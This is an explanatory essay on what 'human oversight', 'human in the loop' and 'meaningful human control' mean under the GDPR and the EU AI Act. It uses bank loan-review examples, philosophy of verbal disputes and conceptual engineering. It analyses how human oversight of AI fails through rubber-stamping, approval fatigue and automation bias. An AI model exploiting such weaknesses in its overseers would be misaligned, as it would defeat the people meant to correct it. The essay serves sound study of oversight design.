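# What "human oversight", "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control" mean in AI regulation, and what they should mean

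## The words used in AI law for human involvement

AI laws in the European Union and elsewhere require people to supervise, correct or take part in what automated systems do. The usual names for this are "human oversight", "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Lawyers, engineers and campaigners often use the three terms interchangeably, and they disagree about what each one requires.

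Suppose a bank scores loan applications with an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use. When the score is low, the system recommends refusal and the file goes to a trained employee who can overrule it. She spends about forty seconds on each file, and last month she confirmed 597 of 600 recommendations. The bank's compliance officer and a lawyer from a consumer group have both watched her work. The compliance officer says that the bank has human oversight, and the lawyer says that it does not. More observation would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree about her training and what she does.

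Each could find support in the research on compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of testing for oversight. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the reviewer has received training and a warning about trusting the system too much, and whether she has a stop button. With an empirical test, researchers watch reviewers at work for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs and overrule the outputs they should. The bank would pass the checklist, but nobody knows how it would do on the empirical test, and the compliance officer may answer that the law never required one.

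### Three origins of the loop

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human has a different job in each.

In engineering, a control loop is a repeated cycle of measuring what a machine is doing and adjusting it. A pilot who flies by hand is part of the loop. When an autopilot runs the loop, the pilot watches and steps in if something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, drew up a ten-level scale for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At one level, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next, it announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the person stops it.

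Those two neighbouring steps correspond to the distinction later writers draw between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. A human is on the loop when the decision would go ahead anyway but the person can stop or change it. The bank's reviewer is in the loop if no refusal goes out until she clicks, and on the loop if refusals go out at five o'clock unless she objects.

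Engineers have long doubted that people monitor automated systems well. Mitchell and her co-authors cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system can do by itself, the more its operator loses skill and awareness, leaving the operator least prepared when intervention matters most.

In the debate on autonomous weapons, which took off in 2013, diplomats and campaigners were also concerned about who authorises an attack, and who is responsible for it, when a weapon can select and attack targets with no further human command. Having a person merely catch malfunctions did not address that concern. The phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced into the debate, therefore sets a standard that a person at the controls may still fail to meet.

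Machine learning engineers also use "human in the loop" to describe people who help build a system. These people label data, rank a model's answers or correct its mistakes, and developers train the model on the results. A contractor who ranks a chatbot's answers is "in the loop" in this sense, even though she will never see the answers it gives later and could not stop them.

Mitchell and colleagues find that the user of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction) now has all three jobs. By clicking to approve the agent's request for permission, the user is supposed to prevent harm and authorise the action, while developers may use the record for further training. Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

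### The legal texts

EU law has the most detailed provisions, and three articles matter most.

The oldest of these provisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

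Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the reviewer's forty seconds make the refusal a human decision, the article does not apply, and the applicant loses the right to human intervention and the article's other protections. Courts have begun to rule on how much human involvement is enough to take a decision outside Article 22.

Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reads it as a general ban with exceptions and objects that the European Commission wants to move away from the ban. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the Commission's proposed change to the article. The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital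 rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing wording stands until those talks produce a new law.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is where "human oversight" becomes a legal requirement in its own right. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems. These include the uses in a list called Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The main duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 4, which appears on the European Commission's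 *Article 14* page as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five things that the provider must enable the overseer (the person to whom oversight is assigned) to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and "duly monitor" its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on its output;
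- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

Paragraph 4 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do the things on this list, so a provider can comply with a system whose overseer never overrides anything, provided that the overseer could. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, also reads the article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, rather than that a human be present. He runs a compliance firm, so he has an interest in the subject, but the wording supports him. He adds that regulators can see that the deployer has named someone and that the person has attended a course, but cannot easily see whether that person is able to override the system.

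Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where it is considered disproportionate.

Article 26 covers the deployer, which is whoever uses the system under their own authority (the bank, in the example). According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers can organise the work as they choose, as long as they carry out the measures the provider has indicated. Neither article specifies how long a review should take or how many errors an overseer should catch.

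The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same two dates. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection.

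Similar terms appear outside these articles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, that organisations define and document their processes for "human oversight". The OECD's AI principles, as revised in 2024, include "human agency and oversight" among the safeguards that those who build and run AI should provide for. Langer and colleagues note that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have less specific requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

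The terms vary even within EU law. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto distinguish between oversight under the AI Act, intervention under the GDPR, and review under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Digital Services Act lets a platform remove a post automatically but requires "appropriately qualified staff" to be involved when the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto would like legislators to consider common definitions. The AI Act's list of definitions currently has no entry for "human oversight".

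The words "in the loop" and "meaningful" do not appear in any of the three articles. Commentators add them, and can change the described requirements in doing so. For example, Mitchell and her co-authors say governance frameworks require humans to keep meaningful control of high-risk systems and make the final decisions, but Article 14 contains no general rule that a human must make the final decision.

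### Unclear words and inattentive reviewers

Some of the problems with these texts come from their wording and some from the people who do the reviewing. Five terms help distinguish the two kinds of problem.

A term is vague when its meaning does not settle borderline cases, and "duly monitor" in Article 14 is an example. An overseer who studies every output as it appears can duly monitor the system, and one with no access to the outputs cannot, but it is unclear whether an overseer with time to sample only one decision in fifty can. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate", which applies to all five abilities, creates more borderline cases. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could afterwards defend whatever it had done as the best possible option.

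Ambiguity is a different defect, in which an expression has two or more distinct meanings. "Human in the loop" can refer to a person whose approval a decision needs or to a person whose labels trained the model. Schwemer and Koivisto, in their Verfassungsblog essay, use it more widely, for any process in which human involvement is an important but not the exclusive part. Their usage includes the platform employee who looks at a complaint after the software has removed the post. "Solely" in Article 22 arguably has two meanings as well. It could mean that no person takes any part in the decision, or that no person has a real influence on the result. The bank's refusals fall outside the article on the first reading but may fall under it on the second. The second reading is also vague, since influence comes in degrees, so a court that chose it would still have to decide how much influence is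 enough.

A precisification is one way of making an unclear term exact. "Duly monitor" could become "check a random fifth of each day's decisions" or "catch nine in ten of the errors that a tester has planted". Both are defensible, and an overseer might meet one and fail the other. Legislators sometimes make a vague term partly exact themselves. Article 26, for example, requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is vague, but it also sets an exact minimum of six months.

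Rubber-stamping means approving a system's outputs without exercising judgment on them. Under Article 26, police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of a system that identifies people afterwards, for instance from recorded footage. Applying this rule depends on telling rubber-stamping apart from real review. If an officer signs off every match without comparing the faces, the decision rests on the software as much as it would without the signature.

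Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system, and it can affect people who are trying hard. In a trial Bauer cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Article 14 names the bias but only requires the provider to enable the overseer "to remain aware" of it, which doesn't guarantee that the overseer will avoid it.

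The reviewer's 597 approvals out of 600 fit rubber-stamping and automation bias equally well, and they also fit careful work on a system that was right 597 times. The compliance officer and the lawyer cannot tell from the approval rate alone which of these happened, so they would need more evidence or an agreed standard, and probably both.

Oversight can be held to many standards, and the choice affects both cost and safety. If oversight means a trained person with a stop button, banks can comply cheaply and auditors can check them quickly, but the errors that Article 14 is meant to prevent may get through. If it means proof that reviewers catch errors, compliance becomes expensive, and small firms may struggle to pay for the tests. All these terms therefore raise the questions of which meaning would make AI systems safer if people acted on it, and who benefits while the meaning stays unclear.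 For example, a bank that can already describe forty seconds per file as oversight has little reason to ask for a definition.

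## What the words are for, and when a dispute over them is only verbal

The compliance officer and the lawyer agree about what the bank's reviewer does but disagree about whether it is human oversight. Philosophers call this a verbal dispute, and their stock example is a story William James told in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. If it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, the south and the west, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it and then on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. Someone who accepts both of these sentences has nothing left to argue about.

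In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. If only part of the dispute arises this way, it is partly verbal.

On this definition, whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or factual depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about. "She reviewed the file" can start a verbal dispute between two people who know that she looked at it for thirty seconds, and a factual one between two people who disagree about whether she opened it. Agreement can also be verbal, as Chalmers notes, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand a word in it differently. For example, two political parties can vote for "human oversight" with different arrangements in mind and notice the difference only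 when a regulator starts to enforce it.

The definition also covers people who try to use a word correctly but get it wrong. The compliance officer and the lawyer presumably both want "human oversight" to mean whatever it means in the AI Act. If so, they are talking about the same thing, and a court could find that one of them is mistaken. Chalmers still counts their dispute as verbal, because the mistake is about a word and they agree about the bank.

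Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that Chalmers's definition assumes every speaker has beliefs, at least tacit ones, about what words mean, whereas people learn to use words before they can make judgements about them. Chalmers had acknowledged that his definition works best on that assumption, and he offers a rougher test that doesn't need it. Under that test, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if the parties, being reasonable, would agree about the sentence once they agreed about the word. The objection matters little for regulation, because lawyers and compliance officers have many explicit beliefs about legal terms.

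### Taking the word away

People often cannot say what they mean by a word, so comparing their definitions is an unreliable way to spot a verbal dispute. Chalmers suggests the method of elimination instead. The parties stop using the disputed word and any undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. It counts as part of that dispute if agreeing that it is true would lead them to agree that the original sentence is true, and agreeing that it is false would lead them to agree that the original is false. If they find such a sentence, and their disagreement over it isn't also verbal, the dispute was at least partly substantive and they can discuss that part. If they find none, the dispute was wholly verbal, except in the case of a few very basic words.

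*Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a set of lecture slides by Chalmers, contrasts an argument over whether Pluto is a planet with one over whether Oswald killed Kennedy. People will agree about Pluto once they settle what "planet" means, but settling what "killed" means won't end the argument about Oswald, because they disagree about who fired the shots.

The reviewer at a second bank works faster, confirming or reversing 1,000 automated loan recommendations in a working day. That allows about 30 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. No decision goes out until she clicks. The bank's terms and conditions promise customers that every loan decision has "a human in the loop". The compliance officer says the bank keeps this promise, and the lawyer from the consumer group says it doesn't.

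The officer and the lawyer agree to stop using the terms "in the loop", "oversight" and "control". They still agree that no decision goes out until the reviewer clicks, and that she spends half a minute on each file. But they may disagree about whether she would change a wrong recommendation. Perhaps the officer thinks that an experienced reviewer can spot a bad file in thirty seconds, and the lawyer thinks that she just clicks through. In that case their dispute is partly about the reviewer, and defining the terms, even in a statute, won't settle that part.

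Suppose auditors go through one day's files at leisure and find that 40 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and that she reversed six of them. The officer and the lawyer both accept the finding. They can now describe everything that happens at her desk in the same words, but they still disagree about whether she is in the loop.

For arguments of the form "What is X?", Chalmers has a special version of the method, the subscript gambit. The parties replace the contested word with numbered words, one for each side's definition. If one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices, they can talk about freedom₁ and freedom₂. They may still disagree, for instance about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they instead agree about everything that comes with either kind of freedom,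 their dispute was only verbal.

At the bank, a reviewer is in the loop₁, the strict sense, if no decision is issued without her. She is in the loop₂ if she would change a wrong result. An employee who can recall refusals until five o'clock and who catches nearly every mistake is in the loop₂ but not in the loop₁. The reviewer with 1,000 files is in the loop₁ but mostly not in the loop₂, since she let 34 of the 40 wrong recommendations through. The officer and the lawyer can both accept that description. Numbering the senses removes only the ambiguity. Sense 2 is still vague, as the word "mostly" shows, because someone has to say how many wrong results she must change.

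### What is left over

In most of philosophy, Chalmers would tell the two of them to drop the dispute. A person might accept both numbered sentences and still insist that there is a further fact about whether the reviewer is *really* in the loop. Chalmers finds it hard to see what that fact could be, apart from a fact about how people use the phrase.

At the bank, though, customers have a contract, and somebody must decide whether the bank has broken it. Chalmers makes an exception for such cases, because disputes over words can have serious practical consequences when a law, contract or promise depends on what the words mean. He mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting mere contradiction. Kocurek's *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* gives a real example. New York charges a sales tax of nearly 9% on sandwiches,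 and a state tax bulletin lists burritos as sandwiches. A shopkeeper who objects may agree with the tax office about what a burrito contains and disagree only about whether it counts as a sandwich.

Kocurek therefore distinguishes merely verbal disputes from wholly verbal ones. In a merely verbal dispute, the parties misunderstand each other, as when one says that a friend went to the bank, meaning a financial bank, and the other denies it, thinking of a riverbank. In a wholly verbal dispute, the parties may know that they use the word differently, and they disagree about how to use it. Once the officer and the lawyer have numbered their senses, their dispute is wholly verbal.

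They can still argue about which sense the duty should attach to, and they can do so without the banned phrase: should a bank be free to refuse people loans when the employee who signs each refusal would miss most of the mistakes? That disagreement is substantive, but by Chalmers's rules it is not part of the original dispute, because it bears on "she is in the loop" only through a view about what that phrase means or ought to mean. He treats Pluto in the same way. People who disagree about whether astronomers should define their terms to suit science may disagree about "Pluto is a planet" as a result, but only through the word "planet". So the argument about the reviewer was verbal, and behind it was an argument about policy that neither side had stated.

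Barring the disputed word may not help with the policy argument. Suppose the officer and the lawyer disagree about whether a lender *ought* to refuse someone because of a calculation nobody has checked. If "ought" is barred, they can use "should" or "right", which express much the same idea, and without any such words they cannot state their disagreement. Chalmers calls concepts of this sort bedrock, and he includes certain moral concepts among them. Being unable to state the dispute in other words does not make it verbal. "In the loop" is far from bedrock, since it is easy to replace.

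### Arguing about a word without saying so

People who disagree about how a term should be used rarely say so. Instead, one says "she's in the loop" and the other says "no, she isn't". Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker pushes for a way of using the term by using it that way, while both appear to be arguing about her role.

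In their simplest example, two cooks taste a chili, and one says it is spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but they argue because, in a shared kitchen, calling a dish spicy tends to stop people from adding more spice. Plunkett and Sundell also discuss a sports radio debate about whether Secretariat, a racehorse, belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The speakers knew how fast he was and what he had won. They disagreed about whether to call a horse an "athlete", probably because they had different views about who deserves that recognition.

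The example nearest to AI law is "torture". One speaker says waterboarding is torture, using the United Nations definition, which covers severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. Another says it is not, using a definition formerly used by the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or the permanent impairment of a significant body function. Both may be speaking truly, given what each means by the word. They still have much to disagree about, because a community that accepts the narrower definition will treat its prisoners differently.

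*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell 2023) separates disputes over how people do use a term from disputes over how they should use it, and calls only the second kind "negotiation". Legal argument tends to mix the two. A lawyer who tells a court that "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR means "without real human influence" presents this as what the law already says. Where the text leaves the point open, a court that accepts the reading also helps decide what the word will mean from then on. Some negotiations are only about where to draw the line in a vague term, such as how many outputs an overseer must look at to "duly monitor" a system. The bank's dispute is about more than where to draw a line, because sense 1 and sense 2 measure different things.

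Plunkett and Sundell list several reasons people enter these negotiations, including coordinating with colleagues, winning a political campaign, intimidating an opponent, having fun, and advancing a normative view while dodging accountability for it. The last reason fits the bank rather well. Saying "Thirty seconds is as much attention as an applicant is owed" would invite an argument. The compliance officer can press for the same outcome by saying "She is in the loop", which sounds like a description of the office. The officer may not be doing this on purpose, since speakers often don't know their own motives and may sincerely deny that they are arguing about a word.

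Marques disputes this account in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Schroeter, Schroeter and Toh, in *The Limits of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, defend the older view that people who really disagree about law or morals must share the meanings of their key terms. They also argue that Plunkett and Sundell's reasoning undermines the account it is meant to support. Plunkett and Sundell infer from the way two people apply "torture" to different cases that they mean different things by it, and then explain the remaining disagreement as one about which meaning best fills the word's role. But people can also differ about the role. If one thinks the definition of torture should take account of human dignity, and the other thinks it should also take account of collective security,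 then by the same reasoning they have different roles in mind. Each is then saying which meaning suits their own version of the role, so they are talking past each other again.

The bank's dispute could easily go this way. The officer may think the promise of a human in the loop exists so that a named employee signs every decision, while the lawyer may think it exists so that someone catches mistakes. Sense 1 suits the officer's purpose and sense 2 suits the lawyer's, so both could be right about the fit and be no closer to agreement. The objection is strong if the parties leave the term's role unstated, but much weaker once they say what they think the term is for, because they can then argue about that directly.

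Kocurek points out that a person can use a word one way while thinking people should use it another way. In his example, someone goes on calling Pluto a planet out of nostalgia while admitting that the astronomers' newer definition is better. A bank's lawyers might likewise think that sense 2 would be better for everyone but keep to sense 1 because it costs less, so persuading them that sense 2 is better would not change their usage.

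### Choosing a meaning by its job

Conceptual engineering means assessing what a word or concept does and designing, revising or replacing it to do its job better. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, describes two approaches. On the first, a good concept matches the way the world is really divided up. On the second, which he calls functionalist and adopts, a concept has a function, and its best meaning is the one that best fulfils that function. The functionalist approach suits terms like "human oversight", since it is doubtful that there is a natural boundary between oversight and its absence. Chalmers ends up close to this view. He recommends asking which roles we want X to play, and then seeing what can play them, instead of asking "What is X?"

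Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, divide conceptual engineering into three phases. The first is to find out what function a concept has now, the second is to ask whether it should have that function, and the third is to look for the meaning that would serve best. That meaning may be the present one, one borrowed from another field, or a new one. Marriage is an easy case. If its function is to give a special legal and social status to a range of close relationships, a definition that includes same-sex couples serves that function better than one that excludes them.

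Their longer example is a social network whose designers want to keep its users free. They assume, as a simplification, that people call someone free to indicate that the person stands in an acceptable relation to the powerful. Two familiar meanings of "free" are that nothing gets in your way and that you can run your own life. Users of the big platforms arguably count as free in both senses, because the companies mostly refrain from interfering with them. But neither meaning takes into account that the companies could interfere whenever they liked. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven therefore borrow a third meaning from political philosophy, freedom as non-domination, under which a slave with a kindly master is unfree because the master could turn unkind at will. Only a designer who adopts this third meaning has to do something about the companies' power. Similarly, engineers with different conceptions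 of control will build different machines.

Van de Poel draws four questions from case studies like these:

1. What is the current, or dominant, conception of the concept?
2. What functions does the concept fulfil, or do we want it to fulfil?
3. In what ways does it work badly at present?
4. What new conception would restore its function or fulfil it better?

He suggests adding a trial period, in which people use the new conception and adjust it in the light of what happens. His own illustration is control over self-driving cars, and the answers come from earlier work by Veluwenkamp. The dominant conception is that a person controls an outcome if that person can causally influence it. The concept has two functions, to reduce the risk we expose others to and to let us hold the right people responsible. Designing an autonomous car for causal influence does not serve these functions well enough.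 The proposed replacement is a definition of "meaningful human control" that looks to the reasons the system responds to. (He thinks that people can design specific concepts like this one, but not everyday ones like control in general.)

The same questions apply to the bank. The dominant conception there is sense 1, a click on every file. If the promise of a human in the loop is meant to protect customers from wrongful refusals, that conception works badly, because 34 of the 40 wrong recommendations went through. A better one might require the reviewer to catch nine in ten of the wrong recommendations. A trial would probably show that nobody can do this with 1,000 files a day, and the bank would have to hire more reviewers or send them fewer files. Most of this depends on the answer to the second question. Someone who thinks the promise exists only to get an employee's signature on each decision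 will find nothing wrong at the third.

The objection that this kind of project changes the subject goes back to P. F. Strawson in 1963. Customers wanted to know whether a human was in the loop. If the bank or a regulator gives the phrase a new meaning and then answers yes or no, it has answered a different question from the one they asked.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven reply that two exact meanings of a word concern the same subject if they fulfil the same function. Most ordinary words are loose enough that people can make them exact in several ways and still be talking about the same thing. John Rawls gave "justice" an exact meaning with his principles of fairness, and he was still talking about justice because his definition served the same function of assigning rights and duties. Someone who defined "just" as "hot" would have changed the subject. Van de Poel concedes more. He allows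 that people who adapt a concept to a new function have arguably changed the subject, but he thinks a functionalist can accept this, since what matters is whether the resulting concept does something worth doing.

The reply works well for a word with one agreed function. When a word has several functions, a definition that keeps one and drops another will seem like a clarification to some people and a change of subject to others. The officer could accuse the lawyer of changing the subject by asking for a catch rate, and the lawyer could say that the officer changed it first by treating a promise of protection as a promise of signatures. Assessing either charge requires a list of what the words are supposed to do.

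### Four purposes

Laws and debates about human involvement in AI suggest four purposes for the terms:

- Reducing harm. Article 14 of the AI Act gives this as the aim of human oversight. It is also one of the two functions of control in van de Poel's example. At the bank, the harm is mainly that people who qualify for loans don't get them.
- Keeping people able to correct or stop a system. The override and the "stop" button in Article 14 belong here. This ability has value even while a system works well, because it may fail later, or people may change their minds about what they want from it.
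- Making someone answerable. This was one of the concerns in the debate on autonomous weapons, and holding the right people responsible is the other function in van de Poel's example.
- Treating affected people with respect. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR serves this purpose. An applicant may reasonably mind that nobody considered her case even if the refusal was correct.

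The safety goals are to reduce harm and to keep people able to correct or stop a system. Answerability and respect are also good reasons to involve a person, but an arrangement could serve both well without reducing errors.

Oversight in sense 1 does well on answerability, at least on paper, because every decision at the second bank carries the reviewer's name. But it may be unfair to blame her for a mistake she had thirty seconds to find. She also has a crude power to stop the system, since no decisions go out if she stops clicking. This kind of oversight does little to reduce harm, and the applicant gets at most half a minute of attention from a reviewer who will never hear her side.

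Sense 2 does better at reducing harm. If that were the only purpose, though, the bank would have no particular reason to use a human. A second program that caught nine in ten of the wrong recommendations would do as well and would not get tired. But the applicant would have nobody to talk to, and the program could not be held responsible for a decision. Sense 2 also covers only single files. A reviewer might catch most mistakes and still have no authority to shut the system down when it starts refusing nearly everyone from one part of town.

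Even the two safety goals can require different measures. Suppose the auditors also found that the reviewer had reversed ten correct recommendations. The bank then made 44 wrong decisions that day, the 34 she missed and the ten she introduced. Without her, it would have made 40. If the bank replaced the file-by-file review with a manager who could switch the system off, it would make slightly fewer errors and have a more reliable way to stop the system, but nobody there would have looked at the applicant's file before refusing her.

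## Defining oversight by the human's place in the decision process

Some researchers define the terms by the person's causal role in the decision and treat the person's skill and attention as a separate matter. Anyone can check this role by seeing whether decisions still go out when the person is absent. Loan decisions stop without the reviewer who clicks on every file but continue without the manager who can switch the system off.

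*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the most detailed definitions of this kind. Baum and Laux think the metaphor of being "in" or "on" a loop hides more than it explains, so they ask what the person's action contributes to the decision. Their scheme covers only people who act while a system is operating, so it excludes a contractor who ranks a chatbot's answers for training.

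### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux use both loop terms in the strict sense and make them more exact. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, because the process cannot "effectively" produce a decision without her. They compare a person on the loop to a switch, because the process runs without her unless someone outside it intervenes, but she can change a decision or alter the process itself.

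An approval requirement and a veto window are levels 5 and 6 on the engineers' scale of automation, but Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between them. If the bank's reviewer falls asleep at her desk, an approval requirement keeps applicants waiting, while a veto window lets the refusals go out at five o'clock without anyone having looked at them.

Anyone designing a safe system needs to know what happens when the human fails, which is a strong reason to define the terms by the human's place in the decision process. The definition is also easy to check. An auditor can find out whether decisions go out without the reviewer, and does not have to judge how carefully the reviewer thought about them. Programmers can also write the role into software. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) proposes a language for dividing software development between people and AI agents.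 One setting makes the agent wait for a human's approval, and another lets it go ahead and keep a log.

The definition also lets people describe an arrangement without praising it, as the compliance officer and the lawyer could once they had numbered their senses of the term.

A person who watches and does nothing is harder to classify. If a decision cannot take effect without her endorsement, Baum and Laux count her as a gate, even if her endorsement has become routine. If the decision can take effect without it, her inaction makes no difference to that decision, though her presence may still matter because she would have stopped a bad one. When she stops a decision, she becomes necessary to that outcome, whereas a gate is necessary to every outcome.

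### Before, during and after

People on the loop can make corrections at three times. In synchronous correction, the person can step in before a decision takes effect. This includes a reviewer who checks the whole day's refusals before the letters go out, because elapsed time does not matter. In asynchronous correction, the person reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory correction, the person sets limits in advance, for example by barring the system from refusing anyone over a missed payment more than six years old.

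Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory correction from ordinary design, which can seem similar, by three features taken together: the person sets the limits after the provider has put the system into service, sets them for a particular use, and can revise them based on what the system does.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, applied the scheme to a real case. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, who read logs of 159 students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and commented on its answers. Faas and colleagues classify this as asynchronous correction. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first, and the assistant received an update based on them only once. The tutors stayed unsure whether their work mattered. Their doubt was reasonable on a strict reading of the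 definition, because their comments could change the assistant only when somebody else passed them on. Checking whether trained people regularly reviewed the logs would not have revealed this problem.

Anticipatory correction matters most for AI agents, which may take dozens of small actions an hour. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose agent answers her mail and arranges her meetings. If she had to approve every action, she might as well do the work herself. So she writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should respect and the conditions under which it must hand control back to her. Later she reads the records and revises the agenda. In one example, the agent declines each meeting for a good reason, but over a week most of the people it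 turns away are students who need supervision, a problem she could not have seen from any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues argue that this fits Article 14 of the AI Act. For instance, people can *duly monitor* a system when they can check its records against the agenda. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is stricter about timing. It reads Article 14 as requiring that people can intervene in a system and interrupt it, and rejects a consent screen that appears only before the work starts. The two positions are compatible as long as the agenda actually brings a human back in during the work, rather than only asking for consent beforehand.

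Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They also think that current agents probably do not meet their conditions, and that if anticipatory oversight is necessary for high-risk agents, organisations should not deploy them until they meet those conditions.

### Whether a gate can be an overseer

Being on the loop is not enough to make someone an overseer. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a system's operation and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. They don't specify how much reduction is substantial.

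They then claim that oversight implies the corrective role. An overseer, as such, is not a necessary link in producing decisions, so a person who must click "approve" on every decision does not become an overseer by clicking. Faas and colleagues put it more bluntly and write that a gate passed as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". (Baum is an author of both papers, so this is not independent support.)

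Baum and Laux conclude that a well-run human veto under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the human sign-off that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require. On its wording, the test in Article 22 is whether a human took part in the decision, and a reviewer who clicks through 1,000 files meets that test. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, which Baum and Laux take to mean oversight by someone with a real ability to intervene.

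The word "may" matters because the argument compares a careless reviewer who must approve each decision with a careful overseer who can intervene. A careless overseer would be no better than the careless reviewer, and Article 14 requires only that the overseer be enabled to intervene. Courts can also read "solely" in Article 22 as requiring real human influence, which the reviewer with 1,000 files would struggle to show. And Article 22 can give the applicant a right to reach a human and contest the decision, whereas Article 14 is addressed to the people who design the system. Still, the comparison shows that requiring a human in the decision process is a poor way to ensure that someone checks the machine.

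The claim that an overseer cannot be a gate is more doubtful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval of each decision as the strongest of three models of oversight, though it adds that approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. At a third hypothetical bank, a well-trained reviewer must sign every refusal, has twenty minutes for each, and catches nearly all the mistakes. She is prepared, she monitors, and she intervenes when necessary to reduce risk, so she seems to satisfy every part of the definition of an overseer, even though no refusal goes out without her. The wording of that definition does not require that a decision be able to go ahead without the overseer. Baum and Laux get that condition from a further premise, that supervising a process means standing outside it.

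The AI Act doesn't consistently share the premise. Its two-person rule for remote biometric identification is a gate, but it appears in Article 14(5), within the article on oversight. Recital 73, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's aims, calls the rule "an enhanced human oversight requirement" and allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system (text from the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

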